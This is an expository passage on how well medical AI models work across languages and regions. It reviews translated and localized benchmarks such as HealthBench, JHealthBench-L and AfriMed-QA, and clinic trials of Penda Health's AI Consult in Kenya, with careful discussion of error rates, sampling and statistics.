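Many regions will have no test results for years, so health services need a default assumption. One view is that they should presume a model unsafe in a region until someone has tested it there. *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* (2026), which compared answers in English and Turkish, argues that no model should reach patients "on the basis of English performance alone." Some of Gemini's Turkish answers were cut off. A good English result would not reveal such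 a failure, and the scores that pooled both languages hid it.

The opposite view is that the leading models now transfer so well that a health service can presume they are safe until it sees evidence of a problem. The best support for this view is *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study in which experts rated answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda on a scale of 1 to 5. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2, scored an average of only 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English, and they scored higher than local doctors and nurses in both languages.

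Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) tested five models in Kenya on 507 cases written by nurses (*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*). They conclude from their results and Rwanda's that leading models "can generalise effectively to front-line African healthcare." They call for further evaluation with real patients and do not argue for skipping local tests.

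These results are strong evidence that a leading model will not usually fail in places where nobody has tested it. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. Refusing to use a model also has risks, because a health worker with no doctor to ask may have to guess or do nothing, both of which did worse than every language model in NOHARM.

But good average ratings can hide a few dangerous answers. The Kinyarwanda results cover 105 questions. Even if none of a model's answers had been harmful, its true rate of harm could have been as high as 2.8%. The English scores came from different questions, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the 0.15-point gap. The Kenyan test was entirely in English, and the models were told that they were advising nurses in Kenya and should use local guidelines where appropriate. A patient's message might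 not mention the country or ask for local guidelines.

Regional gaps also persist in recent models, including the seven Gemini models that Bergamaschi and colleagues tested. Web search raised their scores on international cases by 4.2 points, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Giving them the right regional guideline raised those scores by 18.9 points. It is therefore more reasonable to presume that a model is safe when the system supplies the local guideline than when the model works without it.

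Neither presumption works as a general rule. Taken literally, the presumption of danger would block almost every use, since any country contains some group that nobody has tested. The presumption of safety rests on the handful of places where researchers have run tests. It seems more sensible to let the default depend on the model and the stakes. For a leading model, the evidence supports a guess that average quality will hold up fairly well in a new region. That may be enough for explaining a leaflet to a nurse who can check the answer, but not for telling parents whether a sick newborn needs a hospital. For a small model in a low-resource language, the evidence favors presuming failure.

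### Why the claim must name the deployment tier

Claims such as "AI is safe in Hausa" or "AI is unsafe in Hausa" are too vague to be true or false, because safety depends on which model Hausa speakers use. Tests in English may not reveal the differences between models. In the Kenyan study, a MedGemma model scored close to the leading models, and Mwaniki and colleagues note that it could run on modest hardware. But the 4B version, which a clinic might choose for offline use because of that result, returned nothing for most of the Hausa questions.

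Size alone does not define the tier. Meditron-70B, an open medical model, is many times larger than the models in the Hausa study. It averaged 3.99 out of 5 in English in the Rwandan study, but its Kinyarwanda output was unusable, so Rutunda and colleagues dropped it from the Kinyarwanda comparison. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (2026), a study of Polish and English cases, also found that the effect of language was "strongly model dependent."

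A model built for a country may not work well in all its languages. Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, gave 20 cases to N-ATLAS, a Nigerian model designed for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. It diagnosed 17 correctly in standard English but only 11 in Nigerian Pidgin. The general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B fell from 16 to 13. Twenty cases are too few to show that N-ATLAS is worse than Llama in Pidgin, but the results give no support for trusting a model because of where it was built.

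A useful claim therefore specifies the exact model and version, any compression, whether the model can search or read local guidelines, and the language and region. Some services will need more than one such claim. Suppose a clinic in Kano sends 80% of its questions to a leading model and uses a small offline model whenever the connection fails. If the leading model is safe 95% of the time and nobody has tested the small one in Hausa, the whole service could be safe anywhere from 76% to 96% of the time, and anywhere from 0% to 100% on days without a connection.

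## Translating and localizing an existing test

A health service may need test cases that fit its own region. Writing them from scratch is slow, so many test-builders start from an existing test. They can translate it, which changes the language but not the medical content, or localize it, which means rewriting the cases and scoring criteria to fit another health system. Translation takes little work, but the answers scored as correct are still those of the original country. Localization corrects many of those answers and takes about an hour of doctors' time per case, but the test still covers only the problems that the original developers chose.

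### Errors in the translation

Machine translations of medical questions are usually good. The medical experts who corrected the 8,000 translated items in *HealMed* rated the machine translations 4.72 out of 5 for accuracy on average and changed only 4.8% of the words. This checking is the labor-intensive part, and the test took 23 experts and two years. Machine translation may be weaker in smaller languages. In Tetun, a language spoken in Timor-Leste, raters gave human translations of medical text 4.43 out of 5 and a language model's translations 4.02, according to *Labadain-MedQA* (2026).

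Even a small error can matter, because one wrong disease name among the options of a multiple-choice question can change which answer is right. To measure the effect on scores, the *HealMed* researchers gave 14 models both the machine-translated and the expert-revised questions. They then calculated

adjusted shift = (revised score − machine-translated score) − (the same difference in English)

English needed no translation, so any difference there must come from something else, such as chance. The table shows the three languages with the largest shifts.

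| Language | Accuracy rating of the machine translation | Words changed by experts | Average size of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 4.71 | 9.1% | 4.9 points |
| Swahili | 4.50 | 1.8% | 3.8 points |
| Zulu | 4.60 | 1.1% | 5.8 points |

The last column shows how much scores changed, not whether they rose or fell. Revision raised some scores and lowered others, so evaluators can't correct a machine-translated score by adding a fixed amount. Light edits can still change scores. The experts changed about one word in 90 in Zulu, yet Zulu had the largest shift.

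Part of each shift is probably chance. The models answered each question once, most at a setting that lets answers vary, and four of the six question sets had only 75 questions each. If a tenth of a model's results on such a set changed at random between runs, its score would move by about 3 points on average. But chance affects every language, and the shifts were smaller in the other five. Translation is a likely reason for the difference, though models may also answer less consistently in Swahili and Zulu.

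A shift of this size matters more when evaluators are measuring a small gap. Models scored 28.9 points lower in Zulu than in English, which is far too much for a 5.8-point translation effect to explain. In Thai they scored only 5.9 points lower, so a 4.9-point error could hide most of the gap or nearly double it.

For questions that required written answers, revision lowered the scores in 18 of 24 combinations of language and question set, though the average shifts were at most 0.12 points on a five-point scale. The researchers suggest that the model grader may have favored the literal wording of machine translations. If so, an unrevised test slightly overstates the models' performance. But in *MultiLoKo* (2025), a general-knowledge test in 31 languages, every model's average score was 2% to 34% lower with machine translation than with human translation.

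Experts may also disagree about what counts as an error. A Thai clinician told the *HealMed* researchers that doctors in Thailand keep many technical terms in English because no standard Thai word exists. Changing a Thai term back into English may therefore reflect how doctors write rather than a translation error.

### When the scoring criteria stay foreign

Even a perfectly translated test can penalize correct answers. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* describes an evaluation of a chatbot that answered Indian women's questions about sexual and reproductive health. Suitable answers lost credit under HealthBench's criteria because their dietary advice didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States, or because their breastfeeding advice omitted American federal law.

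Hisada and colleagues looked for the same problem in Japan in 2025. They had GPT-4.1 translate all 5,000 HealthBench conversations into Japanese and answer them. GPT-4.1 also graded the Japanese answers against the original English rubrics. It scored 0.446, compared with 0.479 on the original test. The largest drop among the seven themes was in global health, from 0.398 to 0.338.

The lower score could mean that GPT-4.1 gives worse advice in Japanese, that the translations contained errors, or that the rubrics don't suit Japan. The experiment can't separate these causes. The researchers ran it once, and no Japanese clinician checked the translations or the grades.

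Some individual cases show a mismatch. When a user with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes asked what to eat, GPT-4.1 suggested lean meat, fish, tofu and natto (fermented soybeans). It got no credit on a criterion that listed foods such as tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt, partly because of the foods it named and partly because it didn't recommend more protein as a way to feel full. A more dangerous criterion rewarded answers that accepted short-term use of clobetasol, a very strong steroid, without a doctor's supervision, although the drug requires a prescription in Japan.

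The researchers then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort the conversations and rubrics by how well they suited Japan.

| | Usable as they are | Need adjustment | Unusable in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 4,106 (82.1%) | 716 (14.3%) | 133 (2.7%) |
| Rubrics | 1,956 (39.1%) | 2,855 (57.1%) | 189 (3.8%) |

The paper calls the second row "rubric criteria". But its counts add up to exactly 5,000, the number of conversations, and most conversations have many criteria. The row therefore appears to count whole rubrics, one per conversation. (The first row adds up to 4,955, so 45 conversations have no label.)

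A rubric needs adjustment if even one of its criteria does, so the 39.1% is compatible with a test in which 93% of the individual criteria work in Japan. If each rubric has 13 criteria, and each criterion has an independent 7% chance of being wrong for Japan, then 0.93¹³, or about 39%, of the rubrics would need no changes. This would still be a serious problem, because most conversations would have at least one bad criterion.

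Many developers of translated tests assume that a correct medical answer is correct everywhere, so they treat any difference between a model's answers in two languages as a mistake. This view has some merit, because a drug works the same way whatever language the patient speaks, and nobody should excuse worse advice in Hindi as a cultural difference. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency* surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States. Anthropologists favored adapting answers to the culture, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. The paper found no studies that tested whether adapted or consistent answers help patients more.

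It seems sensible to change a safety test's criterion when the national guideline, the law or the supply of medicines is different, but to be much more cautious about changing one to fit local habits. For example, widespread use of a herbal remedy for malaria in a region does not make it a safe answer.

### How a team localized HealthBench for Japan

Hisada and colleagues next built JHealthBench-L, a localized test with 79 conversations and 1,022 criteria. They had GPT-5.5 translate HealthBench's conversations and rubrics, excluded those written for clinicians, and then chose 300 candidates across 15 specialties. GPT-5.5 judged that 270 of these needed at least minor edits, so the sample contains more local detail than HealthBench as a whole. They also kept the plain translation for comparison.

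GPT-5.5 then searched Japanese guidelines, government websites and package inserts, and drafted a localized version of every message and criterion, citing its sources. It could replace an emergency number or rewrite a criterion about a drug unavailable in Japan, but it was instructed not to change the points or add, merge or delete criteria.

Five specialist physicians reviewed 80 of the cases, one specialist per case, comparing the original, the translation and the draft. In the 79 cases kept for the final test, they accepted the draft for 80.7% of the criteria, chose the plain translation for 14.5%, rewrote 4.4% and deleted the remaining five criteria. About half of the drafts only translated the text, which partly explains the high acceptance rate, but the specialists also accepted 89.5% of the drafts that made a real change. A busy doctor may accept a plausible draft too readily, so a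 second check is worthwhile.

Two physicians who had not worked on the case then checked each item without knowing whether a model or a doctor had written it. Both approved 93.6% of the criteria. They found problems in 14.1% of the criteria where the specialist had kept the plain translation and in 5.0% of those where the specialist had accepted the draft. A group that included some of the paper's physician authors settled the disagreements. It dropped one conversation, a request to translate English into French, because no Japanese version could test the same thing.

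Only five criteria still contained foreign assumptions when they reached the two reviewers, but these were hard to spot because each included a Japanese term. In one kind of error, the draft replaced a foreign institution with a Japanese one that doesn't provide the same service. This is the typical localization error, and it resembles the Gemini answers that mentioned Britain's emergency number but applied American criteria.

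Replacing names can also create new errors, as one criterion about heparin shows. Patients who take warfarin to prevent blood clots sometimes have to stop before an operation, and doctors may "bridge" the gap with heparin, which wears off faster. The original criterion named enoxaparin, a low-molecular-weight heparin that is a normal choice in many countries. *Perioperative Heparin Bridging in Patients With Mechanical Aortic Valves Undergoing Elective Surgery* defines bridging as treatment with this type of drug. But *The Primary Prevention of Venous Thromboembolism in Patients with COVID-19 in Japan* explains that Japanese national insurance covers it only for specific purposes, such as preventing clots after surgery. The localized criterion therefore names the older, unfractionated heparin.

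A program that replaced "enoxaparin" everywhere in the test would get other cases wrong. The surgical team in *Is laparoscopic colorectal surgery with continuation of antiplatelet therapy safe* followed Japanese guidelines and used unfractionated heparin for bridging, but gave enoxaparin to patients at high risk of clots in the veins. The right drug depends on its purpose as well as the country, so someone with medical knowledge has to read each criterion in context.

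The doctors also found mistakes in HealthBench itself, which translation copies into the new language. These mistakes caused about a third of the 67 problems that the reviewers flagged. One rubric, for a patient with severe chest pain, deducted 8 points if the answer advised following the emergency dispatcher's instructions. Another, about an antidepressant, gave 7 points for suggesting that a tired patient might split or skip a dose, but deducted 10 for recommending such a change without consulting the psychiatrist.

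The physicians' pay came to about 860,000 yen, or roughly 11,000 yen per case. The plan allowed 30 minutes per case for the specialist and 15 for each reviewer, or about 80 hours for 80 cases. At the same rate, the 97 cases needed to estimate a region's safety to within 10 points would cost just over a million yen, and all 5,000 HealthBench conversations would cost about 54 million. These figures exclude the researchers' time and the maintenance a localized test needs as guidelines change. JHealthBench-L, for example, includes criteria tied to Japan's 2025 guidelines on high blood pressure and its 2026 policy on catch-up HPV vaccination.

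### One answer with two scores

An acute chest-pain case shows what localization can change. The original user wrote in Brazilian Portuguese. The translated and localized tests use the same Japanese conversation, so the same answers can be graded against each test's rubric.

Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not to drive. It also mentioned #7119, a medical advice line. The translated rubric offered 9 points for Brazil's emergency numbers, which the answer didn't include, and deducted points because the answer didn't tell the user to take aspirin. The answer scored 0.51 with the translated rubric and 0.84 with the localized one, although the verdict changed on only 4 of the 25 criteria.

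The researchers collected 54 answers to this case, three from each of 18 models. None met the translated criterion about emergency numbers, while 48 met the localized one. The other six told the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department but didn't mention 119. That advice would probably be enough for most adults in Japan.

Someone who saw only the translated results might conclude that every model fails this part of a medical emergency in Japanese. Training a model on the translated rubric could be worse, because the model would earn points for giving Japanese patients Brazilian phone numbers.

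### Why the ranking hardly changed

Across the 18 models, the average score was 0.424 on the translated test and 0.451 on the localized one. To compare the two rankings, Hisada and colleagues used Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, this is

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Eighteen models make 153 pairs. Between the two tests, 139 pairs kept their order and 14 swapped, so τ = (139 − 14) ÷ 153 = 0.817. A reader who looked only at the ranking could conclude that localization had made little difference.

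The individual verdicts changed much more. In 44 of the 79 cases the conversation was the same in both tests, so the researchers could grade identical answers against both rubrics. A model grader sometimes gives a different verdict when it grades the same answer on the same criterion again, so they measured this noise using the criteria that were the same in both versions.

| Type of criterion | Verdicts that differed between the two tests |
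|---|---|
| Identical in both tests (regrading noise) | 7.3% |
| Any change in wording | 17.7% |
| Draft only rephrased the translation | 10.7% |
| Draft adapted the content to Japan | 25.5% |
| Different number of points | 51.8% |

Changes in wording therefore flipped about 10% of the verdicts beyond what noise alone would. Some of those changes fixed mistakes in HealthBench, so the 17.7% does not measure only regional differences. The 25.5% for criteria that the draft adapted to Japan is a better guide to regional differences. Doctors validated the grader only on the localized rubrics, so all comparisons with the translated rubrics are somewhat less certain.

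The ranking can stay the same despite all these flips because it depends only on the differences between models. In the chest-pain case, all 54 answers missed the same 9 points because of the translated rubric, which lowered every model's score without giving any of them an advantage. Averaging also reduces the effect of the errors. The answer from Claude Opus 5.5 gained 0.33 in that case, but a gain of that size in one of 79 cases raises the overall score by only 0.004.

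Even a few swaps can change which model a hospital would choose. Weblab-MedLLM, a model with extra training on Japanese medical material, scored 0.517 on the translated test, compared with 0.497 for GPT-6.1-Sol. On the localized test, Weblab-MedLLM scored 0.510 and GPT-6.1-Sol scored 0.574.

The two tests also overlap heavily, with the same 79 cases, 44 identical conversations and 240 identical criteria. Their high tau is therefore weak evidence that the ranking would hold on questions from patients in Japanese clinics.

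Research outside medicine suggests that whether translated and locally written tests rank models the same way depends on the content. *MultiLoKo* found the same ranking on both. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) found more mixed results after testing 29 models in five Nordic and Baltic languages, on both a translated American test and locally written ones. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the translated and local tests was as high as 0.89 when the local test covered similar exam subjects, but only 0.51 when it covered facts about Sweden. A tau of 0.51 means that about a quarter of model pairs changed order. The Swedish test was also the only one without multiple-choice options, so the format may explain part of the difference.

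Rankings may also agree because both tests mostly measure general ability. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between models' scores on a translated mathematics test and a similar English one. Such a ranking is evidence of mathematical ability but only weak evidence of how well models understand the other languages. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) found that scores on a test written in China correlated more strongly with Chinese users' preferences (0.68) than scores on translated tests did (0.47 and 0.49).

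The more basic problem for safety is that a ranking doesn't show how safe the best model is. Suppose two models are safe in 97% and 95% of the original cases, but in only 60% and 55% of cases from a new region. The ranking is the same, but neither model is fit to use in the new region. On JHealthBench-L, the best model scored 0.627, and even the leading commercial models each triggered 34 to 42 severe penalties, worth 8 to 10 points apiece. A translated test is therefore useful for shortlisting models, but a health service also needs to know how often the chosen model gives dangerous advice.

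### Local problems that the original test leaves out

Localization can correct the answers in a test, but it doesn't add questions the original developers left out. The instructions for JHealthBench-L required GPT-5.5 to keep each case's setting, risk and urgency. The doctors could add criteria, and the final test includes ten new ones but no new conversations.

Because localizing a test adds no new cases, it would leave bigger gaps in a region whose diseases differ more from those in the original. If Nigeria's health ministry localized all of HealthBench's consumer queries, only 29 would be about malaria, by Rajkomar and colleagues' count. Adapting any of those that came from tourists would amount to writing new cases. The localized test would also have no case about a clinic that has run out of artesunate unless the original had one.

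Cases that don't fit the new country also tend to drop out. Hisada and colleagues note that question-writers at Waseda University in Tokyo removed items that made no sense in Japan when they adapted a general-knowledge test. A medical team would have to remove a question about billing Medicare, the American public insurance program. Unless someone writes a replacement question about Japanese insurance, the test loses a case about health systems and shifts toward material that is the same everywhere. Models may do better on that material, since the 18 models in the Japanese study did worse on the criteria specific to Japan than on the test as a whole.

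Reusing the same source can also make worldwide coverage look better than it is. If ten countries each localized the same 79 conversations, they would have 790 cases but only 79 different patient problems, and anything missing from the original would be missing in all ten countries. A health service can look for these omissions by listing the most common and most dangerous reasons people visit its clinics, then checking whether the localized test has enough cases for each. Someone then has to write cases for any reasons the test leaves out.

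## Testing with local clinicians, records and clinics

Local clinicians know why patients come to their clinics, so they can write many of the cases that a localized test leaves out. A health service can also test a model on its own patients' records, including their abbreviations and gaps. The most realistic test is to let staff use the model in clinics and track what happens to the patients. Each method takes more work than the one before. A doctor can write a question in minutes, but experts must remove names from records and label the contents, and a trial may need thousands of patients.

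### Questions from African medical schools

*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) contains 15,275 questions in English from 621 contributors. About 4,000 are multiple-choice questions, nearly all from experts at medical schools. A further 1,236 require a short written answer, and the remaining questions, roughly 10,000, imitate those from patients. The researchers count 16 countries represented in the dataset, including the Philippines, the United States and Australia, which are outside Africa.

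| Country | All questions | Share | Expert multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o accuracy on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 7,577 | 49.6% | 1,452 | 73% |
| Kenya | 2,476 | 16.2% | 562 | 87% |
| South Africa | 2,444 | 16.0% | 54 | 70% |
| Ghana | 1,572 | 10.3% | 1,495 | 82% |
| Malawi | 465 | 3.0% | 347 | 85% |
| Eleven others | 741 | 4.9% | 0 | – |

Half of all the questions in AfriMed-QA come from Nigeria, and none from Ethiopia, Egypt or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, three of Africa's four most populous countries. A Google blog post about the dataset (Asiedu, 2025) puts Nigeria's share of the expert multiple-choice questions at over 50%, but by the counts in the original paper it is 37%.

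GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, had the best score of the 30 models tested, with 79.3% on the expert multiple-choice questions. It scored 88.1%, or 8.86 points higher, on a set of questions from the American medical licensing exam. The two sets of questions are not matched, so part of the gap may reflect difficulty rather than the change from the United States to Africa. For example, the African questions usually have five options and the American ones four, which makes a lucky guess less likely on the African set, but this explains less than one point of the gap.

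Other results in the paper also suggest that region is only part of the explanation. Of the 29 models with scores on both sets, eight did better on the African questions. Models were more accurate on questions that mention an African place than on those that don't. Trainees wrote most of the questions with place names, and their questions seem to have been easier than the experts'.

Differences between countries have the same problem. GPT-4o scored 17 points lower on the South African questions than on the Kenyan ones, about twice the gap between the African and American sets. But all 54 South African questions are about pediatrics, compared with 22 of Kenya's 562, and models did relatively badly in that subject.

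A better way to isolate local knowledge is to compare questions within the test. Clinicians who rated the models' answers also rated how much African expertise each question required. They gave 1,884 ratings to GPT-4o's multiple-choice answers, and in 370 of these (20%) they thought the question needed at least a little local expertise. They saw possible harm in three of those 370 (0.8%), compared with 1.2% of all the ratings. So there is no sign that GPT-4o was more dangerous when local knowledge mattered, although with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 2.4%. The ratings also suggest that most of the questions, despite their African authors, test medicine that is the same everywhere.

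One apparent regional failure in the paper is almost certainly an error in the published figures. Llama 3 405B, a large open model, is listed as scoring 26% on the Nigerian questions and 70% to 85% on those from the other four countries. Weighted by the number of questions, the five scores average 60%, but the published overall score is 76%. The Nigerian score would have to be about 70% to fit. Anyone who publishes regional results can quickly do the same check.

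All these scores are now mainly of historical interest. Successive OpenAI models scored 56% (GPT-3.5), 76% (GPT-4) and then 79%, so current models probably do better still. Asiedu also reports that Google used the dataset to help train its medical model MedGemma. A high MedGemma score would therefore be hard to interpret unless Google kept the test questions out of the training data.

### Questions from guidelines and health workers

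Test-builders can generate questions from local guidelines where few doctors have time to write them. Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues did this in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), using 178 official guidelines from Brazil's public health system. Their test, HealthBench-BR, has 1,780 statements in Portuguese that a model must label true or false, and is not a translation of OpenAI's HealthBench. GPT-5.2 wrote the statements in pairs, one faithful to the guideline and one with a changed detail, such as a dose or the time between checkups.

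Exactly half of the statements are false, so a model that guesses would score about 50%. It is also possible to work out how many false statements each system accepted:

false statements accepted = statements called true + 50% − correct verdicts

| System | Correct verdicts | Statements called true | False statements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 63.3% | about 34% |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning) | 78.5% | 48.7% | about 20% |
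| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.6% | 49.2% | about 22% |
| Google AI Overview | 70.5% | 69.6% | about 49% |

The first three systems have nearly the same accuracy, but Gemini accepted many more false statements. A nurse who asks whether a wrong dose is correct would be in more danger with Gemini, even though it has the highest score of the four. Google AI Overview, the summary that appears above Google's search results, accepted about half of the false statements. (It gave no answer to 11.7% of the questions, so its figure is less certain.)

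Access to the guidelines mattered more than the choice of model. Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, scored 59.4% by itself and 90.0% when a search program supplied relevant passages from the guidelines. The higher score is over 10 points above that of any leading model tested without such passages, and it fits the earlier results on imaging guidelines and the regional editions of *BMJ Best Practice*.

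HealthBench-BR measures a model's knowledge of clinical guidelines, which is only part of treating a patient. Abonizio and colleagues acknowledge this and have not yet tested their system with health professionals. The benchmark also takes ten statements from each guideline, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one.

Rutunda and colleagues asked 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts to describe typical cases and what they would like to ask a clinician. The workers recorded 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda on their phones, and local nurses accepted 5,609. Malaria accounts for 1,133 of the accepted questions, or 20%, compared with 0.2% in the six test sets that Rajkomar and colleagues audited.

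The nurses sorted the questions into 18 categories based on the workers' official duties. The largest category was "other", with 1,613 questions. Someone writing test questions for each duty on the list might have missed many of these.

The nurses also rejected 1,534 recordings that were inaudible, incomplete or too vague for a clinician to answer well. This made the test fairer, but it removed the kind of question that a model might handle worst and that people would still send to a working service.

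Collecting questions this way was cheap. The workers received phones and travel costs but no pay. Screening a recording cost about $0.48 and correcting its transcript about $1.13, or roughly $10,000 in total for the whole collection. Expert grading cost much more, at $9.17 per assessment, and the experts graded answers to only 524 of the questions.

### Patients' records

Published case reports are an easy source of real cases because doctors have already removed the patients' names and written up the outcome. *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026) describes ClinicalBr, a set of 2,892 cases from Brazilian medical journals, in matching Portuguese and English versions. To test diagnosis, for example, the researchers remove the section that gives the diagnosis and ask the model to supply it. But doctors usually publish a case because something about it was unusual, so a model's average score on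 these cases may be a poor guide to how well it would do with routine clinic patients.

Hospital notes are more typical and much messier. *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* (Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues, 2026) used notes from a Pakistani cancer hospital network with 8.2 million registered patients. Six clinical experts marked items such as diagnoses, tests and drugs in 200 of the notes. The models then had to find these items and answer questions about the notes.

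The researchers first trained four of the five models, all small medical ones, on public datasets that were largely American. These models scored lower on the Pakistani notes than on the public data, by at least 15% for finding items and at least 35% for answering questions. Training them on local notes recovered much of the loss. The fifth model, GPT-3.5, had no extra training and scored 3% to 17% higher on the Pakistani notes than on the public ones.

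Hasheminasab and colleagues conclude that publicly available models were unreliable in Pakistan. That is a fair description of the four medical models, but each has fewer than 0.4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The only general-purpose chatbot in the study showed no regional loss. The researchers tested the models on about 40 notes, a fifth of the total, and finding a drug's name in a note is much easier than deciding whether the patient should take it. The study is better evidence for its testing method than for any claim about current models. A hospital can label 200 of its own notes and check whether a model interprets them correctly before anyone relies on its advice.

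### The first version of AI Consult in Kenya

The most thorough evidence from clinics concerns AI Consult, which checks clinicians' work at Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who train for three years and are not doctors. According to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, the patients range from newborns to the elderly, and many come from informal settlements. AI Consult sends the notes, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o and shows the model's comments to the clinical officer, who makes the decision.

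In the first version, introduced in February 2024, clinicians pressed a button to ask for advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of Kenyan doctors review 1,469 of these consultations. The doctors judged that 99% of the answers mostly or completely followed local guidelines, but 115 answers (7.8%) contained a harmful recommendation, and in 37 of these the safety concern was major. The most common problem was an unsuitable drug. Follow-up reviews found no patient who had been harmed as a result.

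A test without real notes would probably have missed some of the errors. The model read "FGC", which the clinicians used for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although readings are normally a little lower in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 meters above sea level. Someone writing test questions would probably have spelled out the abbreviation and might not have thought about the altitude.

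Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58%). When their own first notes contained a safety problem, the tool led them to correct it only 22% of the time (118 of 547). Agweyu and colleagues infer that clinicians were much more likely to act on bad advice than on good advice, but that may be too strong. When the researchers looked again at the answers with major concerns, they found that many just supported a mistake already in the clinician's notes. Clinicians could "adopt" such advice without changing anything, but they had to change a decision to act on good advice.

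Penda's staff had earlier checked 100 uses of the same version. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that they found no unsafe answers among the 99 they could assess. If 7.8% of answers were harmful, only about one in 3,000 audits of 99 answers would find none. The two groups of reviewers must have applied different standards or looked at quite different cases. The results are easier to reconcile if Penda's staff counted only major concerns, because at a rate of 2.5%, about 8% of such audits would find none.

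### The second version and the randomized trial

In January 2025 Penda introduced a version that runs in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge. The model's instructions now included a summary of the relevant guidelines and details of what Penda's clinics could offer.

Penda randomly gave this version to half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues, most of whom work at Penda or OpenAI, compared the two groups over about 40,000 visits. OpenAI funded the study. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that roughly 57% of visits without the tool had a treatment error, compared with 49% of visits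 with it.

These are large effects, but the physicians saw only the notes. A tool that reminds clinicians to write down what they have asked and done will make the notes look better even if the care stays the same. The largest reduction in errors, 32%, was in taking the patient's history, where one would expect this effect to be strongest. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond. Penda's safety reports contained no cases of harm caused by the tool's advice.

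The rollout also revealed problems that no test set would contain. When many clinicians used the tool at once, its answers arrived too late to be useful, and the developers had to rewrite part of the software. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. In the first month, treatment errors were only about 4% lower, and clinicians often left red warnings unresolved. Penda then appointed experienced users as coaches and told clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. The 13% reduction was measured after these changes.

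Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a stricter test, a randomized trial at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as failures without knowing which group the patient was in.

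Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group. The 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. Suppose that a tool cuts failures from 4% to 3% at one clinic and from 1% to 0.8% at another. If the first clinic supplies 60% of the patients treated with the tool and 30% of the others, the overall failure rate is 2.12% with the tool and 1.9% without it, so the tool looks harmful overall even though it reduced failures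 at both clinics. This is the same weighted-mean problem that arises with regions.

The trial recorded 27 hospitalizations and six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. With no such harm in 4,693 patients, the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious harm from the tool is about one in 1,560. That risk is low for any one patient, but at Penda's 400,000 visits a year it could still mean about 250 serious harms. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

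Even a trial this large has coverage gaps. Only 136 of the 9,347 patients in the main analysis were over 55. The researchers excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment on arrival or could not take part in follow-up. All the clinics belong to one urban private network with better equipment and supervision than many public ones. The results therefore provide little evidence about patients such as an 80-year-old at a rural government clinic.

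Fourteen days may also be too short for a missed diagnosis to show. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits the tool with helping her find signs of a heart defect in an infant. She says she would otherwise have sent the child home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. If she had missed the defect, the child might well have seemed fine two weeks later, and the trial would have counted the visit as a success.

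### Questions nobody planned for

Another Kenyan service shows how hard it is to predict what patients will ask. NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) describes PROMPTS, which began when Jacaranda Health, a maternal health organization, sent pregnant women automatic appointment reminders. The women wrote back to ask whether avocados were safe to eat and whether headaches or swelling were normal. Jacaranda hired nurses to reply and later built an AI system to help. The messages come in English, Swahili and Sheng, a mix of the two, and have grown from fewer than 100 a day to 15,000.

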